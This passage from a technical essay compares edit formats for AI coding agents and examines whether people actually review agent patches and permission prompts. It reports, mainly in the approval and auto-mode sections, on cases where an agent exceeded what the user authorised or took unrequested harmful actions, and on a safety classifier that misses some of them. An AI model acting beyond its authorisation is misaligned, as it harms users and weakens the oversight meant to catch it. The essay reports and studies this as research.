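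The content-anchored diff is the closest of these to an exact-match patch, and it scored within three points of whole files. When the researchers wrote the same diffs as search/replace blocks, the average rose to 55.90, 1.2 points below the whole-file score. But they rejected that style because a block can fail if the code itself contains the markers that separate old text from new. A tool that takes the old and new text in separate fields avoids this problem.

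Larger models may cope better with line numbers. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 48.5 percent with numbered code and context, but it still scored higher with whole files, at 63.9 percent. These models are fine-tuned and small by current standards, so the ranking of formats is more informative than the size of the gaps.

### Line hashes

A line hash combines a line number with a check on the line's content. When the model reads a file, the harness labels each line with its number and a short code calculated from its text. The invoice function from earlier might look like this, with invented codes:

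```
5:c4|def invoice_total(prices, tax):
6:1b|    total = sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
7:9e|    return total
```

To round the total, the model sends the harness the line reference `7:9e` and the new line. It does not have to quote `return total`, or the line above it that distinguishes this function from `cart_total`. If a colleague has since inserted a line at the top of the file, line 7 now contains the tax calculation, whose code is `1b`, not `9e`, so the harness rejects the edit.

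The check is weaker than comparing full text. Two hexadecimal digits allow only 256 codes, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old code by chance. Identical lines also share a code, and in JavaScript many lines contain only a closing brace. An insertion could move a different brace to the line number the model gave, and the edit would go through. If the model replaces a range by tagging its first and last lines, the harness does not detect changes between them. The labels also add input tokens every time the model reads a file, but input is usually cheaper and faster to process than output.

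In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), the security researcher Can Bölük compared line hashes with string replacement and OpenAI's patch format for Codex. Bölük planted small bugs in files from the React codebase, such as a flipped condition or a missing early return, and described each bug in plain English. Sixteen models each attempted 180 tasks three times, and an answer counted as correct if the file matched the original after formatting. With line hashes instead of the patch format, Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7 to 68.3 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's output fell by 61 percent because it stopped retrying failed patches.

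Programmers who discussed the post online objected that these large gains were over the patch format, not string replacement. Most of the models had not been trained on the patch format. Grok 4's patches failed to apply about half the time, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it understood the bugs. String replacement is a fairer baseline because most agents other than Codex use it. Against that baseline, Gemini 3 Flash gained 5 points with line hashes, reaching 78.3 percent. That is a useful gain from changing one tool, but far smaller than a tenfold improvement.

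An attempted replication found no general advantage. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the programmer nwyin tested three models on 20 planted bugs in each of three languages, with one attempt per bug. The table gives the percentage of bugs solved, with string replacement first and line hashes second.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 / 70 | 80 / 85 | 95 / 90 |
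| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65 / 50 | 75 / 70 | 45 / 55 |

Each 5-point difference represents a single task. Over all 180 attempts, string replacement solved 143 and line hashes 136, and the whole difference came from Python. nwyin suggests that indentation may be the reason, since replacing a line with the wrong indentation changes what a Python program does. The line-hash figures come from earlier runs, so something else in the harness could have changed in between. According to nwyin, Bölük's harness also gave models error reports from a language server, which may have helped them recover from bad edits.

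The replication also recorded why string replacements failed. Of 20 failed edits, about 11 quoted code that did not exist, about eight had line numbers copied into the old text, and only one had a stray space. Line hashes might prevent the first two kinds of failure, though a model that recalls a line incorrectly may also be wrong about what to change in it. Sweep had more trouble with spacing in JetBrains editors, which altered the model's code after each edit.

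### Rewriting whole functions

A function-level diff is an exact-match patch whose search text is a whole function. Cheng and colleagues used a parser to find the function around each change, and trained the model to write the old function and then the new one. Applying the edit takes only a text search, with no parser. Cheng and colleagues argue that models have mostly seen complete, well-formed code in training, so a whole function is more natural for them to produce than a few lines cut from the middle of a loop. Aider asks GPT-4 to replace whole blocks for a similar reason.

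The function-level model solved 57.32 percent of tasks, compared with 57.07 percent for the whole-file model. The difference is too small to matter, but it suggests that a patch need not reduce accuracy if the model has trained on a suitable format. The 14-billion-parameter model gained a full point.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Tao and colleagues in which one extra line on each side of a change sharply reduced a model's success, but the two models had different tasks. The diffusion model was given the location of the change, so extra lines could only give it more to get wrong. Cheng's model also had to find the location, and a longer anchor is less likely to match somewhere else. Finding the location can matter a lot. When Tao and colleagues had a model edit individual tokens, it solved 5.2 percent of tasks if it chose the positions itself and 30 percent if the researchers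 supplied them.

Replacing a whole function protects less of the file than a smaller edit does, because the model has to repeat all the function's unchanged lines. When functions are 200 lines long, a function-level patch has many of the problems of a whole-file rewrite.

### No format suits every model

Larger comparisons support search/replace for most strong models, with large exceptions. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 changes from real commits in five programming languages. Each model was given the old and new code and asked to write the difference in a particular format. Because the model could see the finished code, the test measured only whether it could use the notation. The scores show how often applying the model's diff reproduced the new code exactly, apart from blank lines.

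| Model | Unified diff (%) | Search/replace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50 | 7 |

The smallest GPT-4.1 model did far better with the ordinary unified diff. Small changes in notation could also have large effects. When the researchers replaced the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, hoping to make the diff clearer, GPT-4.1 dropped to 8 percent. Removing line numbers lowered its score from 81 to 69, even though the program applying the diff used them only when the location was ambiguous. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers may help a model keep its changes in order. Aider had recommended leaving line numbers out, so even advice based on careful tests may not carry over to a different model.

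Developers of coding agents have mostly settled on string replacement. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of 13 agents and finds it in five, counting Codex's patch format as a variant. The paper takes this as evidence that independent teams found exact text more reliable than line numbers. Some harnesses choose the format by model. Aider has 13 formats, and OpenCode, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), gives GPT models a Codex-style patch tool instead of string-replacement tools. Choosing by model makes sense when a company has trained its models on one format. It also makes benchmarks harder to interpret, because a format can score best just because the model is already familiar with it.

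### Counting tokens and seconds

For a patch with several edits, the output cost is

T(patch) = Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ + hᵢ)

where aᵢ is the number of tokens in the anchor of edit i, bᵢ is the number in its new text, including any context it repeats, and hᵢ is the overhead for the file path, markers and so on. A whole-file rewrite costs N tokens, the length of the new file. The patch is shorter when T(patch) is less than N.

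A patch's anchors and new text are often about the same length, so the patch uses as many tokens as rewriting the whole file when its anchors cover roughly half the file, or somewhat less once overhead is counted. Line hashes remove most of the anchor text, so patches that use them can use fewer tokens than a rewrite until the new text is nearly as long as the file.

Suppose a file has 10,000 tokens and each edit takes 300 (120 for the anchor, 120 for the new text and 60 for overhead). Thirty-three edits take 9,900 tokens, slightly fewer than rewriting the whole file, while thirty-four take 10,200. For a 250-token file, even one edit takes more tokens than a rewrite.

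Models write one token at a time, so output length largely determines the wait. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, measured about 24 milliseconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed:

- the whole file takes 10,000 × 0.024 = 240 seconds
- the patch takes 300 × 0.024 = 7.2 seconds

The ratio stays 33 to 1 at any constant speed, but the number of seconds saved grows as generation slows. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, produced about 26 tokens a second in another experiment. At that speed, the full file would take more than six minutes.

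Failed patches reduce the saving. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the expected number of attempts is

1 / (1 − f)

At the 13 percent failure rate that Sweep initially reported, a patch takes about 1.15 attempts on average. That comes to 345 tokens and 8.3 seconds, plus the time to send the error message to the model and reread the file if needed. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of 6.6 percent for GPT-5 with Anthropic's editing tool, or about 1.07 attempts per patch, and between 18 and 24 percent for three other models, or about 1.22 to 1.32 attempts.

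Even with retries, a patch therefore usually uses fewer output tokens than rewriting a long file. If each attempt takes P output tokens and the file has N tokens, the patch uses fewer as long as the failure rate f is below 1 − P/N, which is 97 percent in the example. With a 400-token file, the same patch loses its advantage at a failure rate of 25 percent, close to the worst rate that Zhang and colleagues measured.

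The formula's weak assumption is that attempts are independent. If a model always changes the same curly apostrophe to a straight one, every attempt will fail, and the formula will badly underestimate the tokens and time needed.

### Why one study finds savings and another finds almost none

The advantage of patches shrinks quickly as files get shorter. Liu used a program to write edits with known answers in several formats, so model mistakes do not affect the token counts. The table gives the average number of output tokens.

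| Material | Whole text | Search/replace | Unified diff | Line references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose documents | 695 | 45 | 67 | 45 |
| JavaScript functions | 104 | 61 | 83 | 51 |
| Python functions | 54 | 38 | 55 | 40 |

Search/replace saved 94 percent of the tokens for the prose documents but only 29 percent for the Python functions. For the Python functions, the unified diff was slightly longer than a full rewrite.

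Cheng and colleagues report token savings of more than 30 percent on long code, which came mainly from letting their model choose between a diff and the full code. On 80 editing tasks with inputs longer than 300 tokens, whole-file answers averaged 648 tokens and content-anchored diffs averaged 613, only 5 percent fewer. When the model could choose between the two, the average fell to 433, 33 percent fewer than whole files, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from about 40 to 33 percent. Choosing between function-level diffs and whole files saved 26 percent with no loss of accuracy.

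The model was trained to choose between formats on examples labelled with whichever format was shorter. In the main training set, where the original code averaged about 207 tokens, the content-anchored diff was shorter only 22 percent of the time. For the short functions common in benchmarks, then, rewriting the whole function usually takes fewer tokens.

Models don't seem to choose well between edit formats without training. Given instructions and one example, GPT-5 picked the shorter format 57 percent of the time, while a small model trained to make the choice did so 91 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to choose between string replacement and whole-file rewriting for each edit, and its editing success rose by 12.5 percentage points. They based the reward on how the edited file compared with the correct one, so the model learned which format worked rather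 than which was shorter.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascaded Code Editing* that search/replace saved almost no tokens compared with writing whole files. DeepSeek-V3 attempted 225 programming exercises from Aider's newer benchmark, with a second try after a failure. It produced 357,100 tokens with whole files and 352,500 with search/replace, a difference of 1.3 percent. Unified diffs took 381,200 tokens and also solved fewer exercises. The researchers call the repeated old code a "context tax", because the model has to quote enough of it to make each anchor unique.

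The anchors make a patch longer than the change it makes, but the exercises also gave patches few tokens to save. DeepSeek-V3 wrote only about 930 tokens per attempt even when it returned whole files, assuming it made a second attempt at each exercise it had failed. Much of that was probably new code. In Aider's earlier Python exercises, the starting files averaged 57 tokens and the reference solutions 243, so a model had to write most of the answer in any format.

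Neither study covers small corrections to files of several thousand tokens, where an agent stands to save the most. Files that Wang and colleagues collected for another part of their work allow a rough estimate of the saving. The original files averaged 3,230 tokens, and the snippets describing the changes averaged 294. Doubling the snippets to allow for anchors gives 588 tokens, over 80 percent fewer than writing out the full file.

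Even a large saving on edits may be a small part of total token use. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used 2.6 million tokens on the same exercises when it returned whole files, about seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. If R1's final answers were about as long as V3's, removing them entirely would have reduced its output by only about 14 percent. An agent also uses tokens for searching and reading. For long reasoning runs, protecting unchanged text and producing a smaller diff are stronger reasons to choose a patch than saving tokens.

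### Copying by line reference

A model can keep the unchanged part of a file without quoting or regenerating it. In Liu's Copy-as-Decode, the model writes a short program whose instructions either copy a range of lines from the original or insert new text. To change line 7 of the invoice file, it would copy lines 1 to 6 and then insert the new line. All line numbers refer to the original file, so an insertion near the top does not shift later references.

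The model's output normally grows by one token per calculation. When Copy-as-Decode reaches a copy instruction, however, the tokens are already known, so the system can add them to the model's working memory in a single pass. On a seven-billion-parameter model, this was 6.8 times as fast as writing them individually for a passage of eight tokens, and 90 times as fast for 512 tokens. The total time is

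L = τ·T(new) + τ·Σ Nₖ / s(Nₖ) + K·c

where τ is the time per token, T(new) is the number of newly written tokens, Nₖ is the length of copied passage k, and s(Nₖ) is the measured speedup at that length. K is the number of copied passages and c is a fixed cost of just over a millisecond for each.

For the 10,000-token file with 120 new tokens, the formula gives 2.9 seconds for the new text and 2.6 for the copied text, if the 90-fold speedup holds throughout. The total of 5.5 seconds is far less than the 240 needed to regenerate the file, but only slightly less than the 7.2 the exact-match patch took. Liu's main speedup figures, up to about 3.4 times for Python functions and 29 times for prose, are relative to regenerating the whole text, and are upper limits that assume the model always picks the right lines. Liu has not built the method into a working service, and developers who use a model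 through a company's API generally cannot add text to its working memory this way.

Line references avoid one weakness of search/replace, which can change the wrong place when the old text occurs more than once. In Liu's comparison of formats on 97 edits, this happened with 11 search/replace patches because the program took the first match. The line references and unified diffs all produced the right result. A tool that requires a unique match would have rejected those 11 patches.

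Wrong line numbers are harder to catch than misquoted anchors, which usually fail to match. If a model writes line 41 instead of line 42, both lines exist, and nothing in the format shows that the number is wrong. When Liu randomly moved the ends of copied passages by up to one line, the share of perfect results fell from 100 to 15 percent. Training on a few hundred examples helped a small model only a little, raising the share of held-out Python fixes it reproduced exactly from zero to between 12 and 17 percent. Including hashes in the references would catch some wrong line numbers but would add a few tokens to each passage.

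A related method speeds up whole-file rewrites without changing the edit format. *EfficientEdit* (2025) treats the original code as a guess at the model's next tokens and has the model check many of them in one pass. It accepts the guess up to the first token where the model disagrees, which is probably where an edit begins. The speed depends on how much the model changes, as *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) expresses in a formula:

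speed ∝ (1 − (1 − D)^(K+1)) / D

D is the share of the code that changes, and K is the number of guessed tokens per pass. With ten guesses per pass, the formula gives about 10 tokens per pass when 2 percent of the code changes, but only 4.6 when 20 percent does. Over-editing therefore makes this kind of rewriting slower as well as harder to review. The model still chooses every token, so it can alter a line that should have stayed the same. A customer who pays by the output token may not save money either, because the answer is as long as before.

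### Models trained to merge draft edits

Another approach divides the work between two models. A large model works out how to fix the bug and writes a draft containing mainly the new code, then a smaller, faster model merges the draft into the file. The large model therefore doesn't need to copy an anchor exactly.

Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to do this merging, using about 118,000 examples. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the drafts for Aider's exercises, the results were:

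| Method | Exercises solved (%) | Total output tokens | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the whole file | 56.0 | 357,100 | 3.76 | $0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 drafts, 14B model merges | 54.2 | 522,700 | 3.14 | $0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 drafts, 0.5B model merges | 38.7 | 511,100 | 2.36 | $0.46 |

The two-model method used almost 50 percent more tokens but took less time and money, because most of the extra tokens came from the cheaper model. The smallest merging model saved the most but lost almost a third of the successful solutions. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the drafts, the 14-billion-parameter merging model raised the share solved from 67.6 to 75.1 percent and reduced the time by 13 percent. It is unclear why merging improved the answers, though writing shorter drafts may keep the large model's output focused on the change.

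Several companies have trained their own models to merge edits into files. According to Bölük, Cursor's had 70 billion parameters, and Cursor found that full rewrites beat Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model, trained on real commits, that reduced waiting times when aiXcoder deployed it. Like the models Wang and colleagues trained, it writes the complete updated file.

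That brings back the risk that exact-match patches were meant to remove, because a model has to reproduce all the unchanged text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an untrained seven-billion-parameter merger made the requested changes to two functions but dropped or damaged two others that the draft had not mentioned. On changes from real commits, the version of the 14-billion-parameter merger used in the table applied 83 percent of drafts with no omissions or unrequested changes, up from 56 percent before training. A bad merge produces no error message, unlike a patch that fails to match.

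Zhang and colleagues kept string replacement but moved it to a second model. The main agent described each edit in plain language, and GPT-5 mini turned the description into an edit to the file. With GPT-5 as the main agent, the share of edits without a formatting error rose from 93.4 to 96.1 percent, but the total cost rose by 10 percent because the agent began reading more files before each edit. The researchers then had another copy of GPT-5 mini read the files and return only the relevant parts. With both helpers, the cost was 18 percent lower than with neither, and the agent solved 72.0 percent of the tasks, up from 69.9 percent.

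Edit success rose much more for the three models that had trouble with exact replacement, from between 76 and 82 percent to about 95 percent. But the share of tasks they solved rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of their failed edits must have been recoverable, in which case the better format saved retries, or have occurred in tasks they would have failed anyway, for example because they misunderstood the problem.

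## Whether people read what they approve

Small patches save tokens and give reviewers less to read. When a patch matches the file exactly but is still wrong, often only a person reading it can catch the mistake, and an approval doesn't prove that anyone read it.

Suppose an agent asks to make the earlier rounding edit, after which `invoice_total` returns `round(total, 2)`. A user who clicks "allow" has given the agent permission to write to this file. A user who reads the diff also knows that the function now rounds its result. Understanding the change takes knowledge that isn't in the diff, such as which other code calls the function. If an annual report adds up 1,000 invoices, rounding each one first could shift the total by as much as 5 dollars. Clicking takes a second and reading the line takes a few more, but finding the report might take ten minutes.

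### The case for small diffs

A three-line patch is easier to review because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and a reviewer has to keep track of the old behaviour, the new behaviour and the reason for the change. It also leaves fewer places to look when something breaks. Rejecting a bad patch straight away stops the agent from writing more patches that depend on it.

*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. It also cites two studies, one by Baum and colleagues, in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes.

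Attention also fades within a single review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. In the paper's own data, which cover 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each additional file lowered the odds that reviewers commented on any given file by 8.7 percent. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60 percent.

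However, the smallest pull requests did not have the fewest bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if a later bug fix changed it. By this measure, the bug rate was over 60 percent in pull requests with two or three files, 35 percent in those with ten, and over 59 percent in those with more than 20. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. They may be right, but these figures are weak evidence. The measure counts more than half of all files as buggy, so it probably includes many that people simply edit often, and the number of files explained very little of the variation in bug rates.

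A more direct test is to split one change in two. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) asked 28 developers and students to review changes to a small Java game. The changes combined a new feature with a refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. Half of the reviewers received both in one pull request, and half received them in two. Those with separate pull requests reported fewer false problems and looked around the code more, but they didn't find more defects or understand the reasons for the changes better.

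With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is still a useful comparison for coding agents, because dividing an agent's work into small patches doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research finding that reviewers also ask about the code surrounding a change, which a three-line diff mostly leaves out.

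Small changes don't reliably get through review faster, either. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites one study of 1,475 pull requests in which size affected review time, and another of 97,463 that could not establish that longer changes stayed open longer. Pull requests probably spend much of that time waiting for a reviewer to start.

Even good reviewers miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54 percent of reviews missed bugs in the commits they approved. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites research at Microsoft that found reviewers rarely caught deep errors of logic, and that the main benefits of review were shared knowledge and code that was easier to maintain. That paper argues for handing inspection over to agents, so its account may emphasize reviewers' failures. But the Microsoft research predates coding agents,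 and it suggests that review is not a dependable way to find bugs, even when a small diff makes it easier.

### How often people click "allow"

A harness that asks before every edit gives the user very small diffs but interrupts them often. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 percent. The two figures may cover different users and commands, so the difference may not be a trend.

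Neither figure proves that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 percent of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate means many users approve by reflex.

Other evidence supports that reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had grown less careful the longer they used an agent. They clicked past prompts they recognised, and when rushed they sometimes didn't review the request. The problem predates coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens when installing an app.

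Some approval prompts leave out what even an attentive reader would need to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to see what code they were approving.

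*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and ranks diffs and plans as the most informative things a harness can show. Most prompts in products, however, show only a one-line command. An exact-match patch can be shown as a diff, which gives the user something worth reading, but the habit of clicking "allow" on commands may well carry over to it.

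Users don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan comes before the work, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what to build, which users mostly decide for themselves anyway. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a revision, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes.

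The approval rates also exclude prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### A test with dangerous commands

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, so Anthropic knew which request was bad. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

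The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier, judging the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
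| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. But the drop is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

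The human score may be too low for real work. A tester in a practice environment risks nothing, while a developer might look harder at a command that could delete the company's database. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side in this test, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. On other data, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

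Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the test in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. In March, the company was more guarded, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The test's artificial setting doesn't easily explain a split as lopsided as 800 to 6, though, so the classifier very probably catches more dangerous commands than a typical person clicking through prompts.

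Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the first because a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

None of this measures how well people review code. People can see on sight that a command that wipes a production database is dangerous, but to spot a reversed comparison they have to know what the function should do. The share of bad patches that people catch could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

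The classifier's score doesn't apply to ordinary patches either. Anthropic explains that auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project directory without consulting the classifier, partly because users can review those edits later through version control. Turning on auto mode therefore removes the approval prompt for an exact-match patch without adding another check on its content, so the edit goes unreviewed unless someone reads the diff afterwards.

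### Users who stop approving each step

People tend to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code users from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

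Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, though some of the increase is automatic, because a user who approves each action can refuse one and has little need to interrupt. An interruption also does not mean that the user was reading code. Users made 32 percent of interruptions to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17 percent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes and are harder to watch.

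Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Later figures for automatic approval will therefore be weaker evidence of trust, because many users will never have made a choice.

Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, users of the mode shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. The mode was optional at the time, so these users or their employers had chosen it. Developers who already delegate a lot to agents have the most reason to switch, and they would probably have produced more pull requests anyway. Anthropic does not describe adjusting for this. If the increase is real and reviewers have no extra time, they have about 20 percent less time for each pull request.

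In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. The same engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, but even they save close attention for work where a mistake would do the most harm.

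### Finding faults in an agent's code

The best independent evidence on checking an agent's code comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks, each involving a single function that a coding agent wrote directly into the file. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

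Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. Most of them did check the code. The researchers followed each attempt through several stages:

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
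| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages.

In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this defect, nor would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To find the defect, participants had to think of that test or notice the missing subtraction in the code.

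Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they didn't. Some of that difference must be the time it took to make the repair, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have caught the remaining defects.

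Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Seeing a failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for reviewing a long run of small patches, since most of them will be correct and each correct one makes the next seem safer.

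The researchers planted these defects in a laboratory study, and how often participants fixed them ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another. The 39 percent average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. But participants missed most of the defects even though the functions were short enough to read in full, so small size alone was not enough to make people catch them.

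### What extra time buys

Reviewers may spend longer on code if they think a model wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker while 32 practitioners reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which tends to shrink when people read closely, was about the same with or without the label. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews.

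Reading AI patches takes time that teams often want to save. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomized trials of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested patch. In the first, reviews took longer when the tool showed its patches to reviewers, who felt responsible for checking them before accepting the change. In the second, the team collapsed the patches for reviewers but kept them visible to the code's author. Reviews were no slower than without the tool, presumably because reviewers had stopped reading the patches.

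Who people think wrote a patch can also affect whether they accept it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. Language models had written all of the fixes, but after each choice the researchers said that one was by a human. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the claim.

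Participants also favoured patches that clearly showed how they fixed the flaw, kept the original behaviour and looked easy to install. These preferences are sensible, and a small patch has an advantage on all three. But the experiment did not test whether people would notice a patch that looked clear but was wrong.

### What maintainers would turn down

Reviewers who know a project well can find problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one or request changes. METR did not tell them which pull requests came from a model.

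The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR scored the models relative to this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scored 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

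Some rejected patches did not solve the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Unneeded code is one likely reason for these complaints about quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The human fixes in the sample altered about 17 lines on average, well below Google's guideline of 100. On changes of that size, people who know the code can evidently object to much that a test suite accepts. METR did not establish that every objection was right, though, and the maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human fixes, which suggests that some objections were matters of taste.

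The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so current agents may do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had only one attempt. In ordinary work, a maintainer would send objections back to the agent, which could often fix a style problem within minutes.

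## How coding agents fail over long unsupervised runs

When a maintainer sends back a pull request, the agent can correct its mistakes. During an unsupervised run, the agent's only feedback is the output of its own commands and tests, and it may build on a mistake for many steps before that output reveals it. An exact-match check provides a little of this feedback, but most failures in long runs are unrelated to the text that a patch replaces.

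### An early mistake carried forward

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the step at which failed runs went wrong. They tested seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of the 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, 1,184 failed. A model drafted notes on each failed run, and two people independently reviewed the run and settled the labels.

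The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The mistake that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In 39 percent of the failures, the agent could no longer have recovered after the mistake.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At its second step it tried to move into the repository, but the command had no effect and gave no error. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong folder, and found out only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. An exact-match check has nothing to compare here, because a new file replaces no old text. Someone who knew the right path could have noticed the mistake in the diffs.

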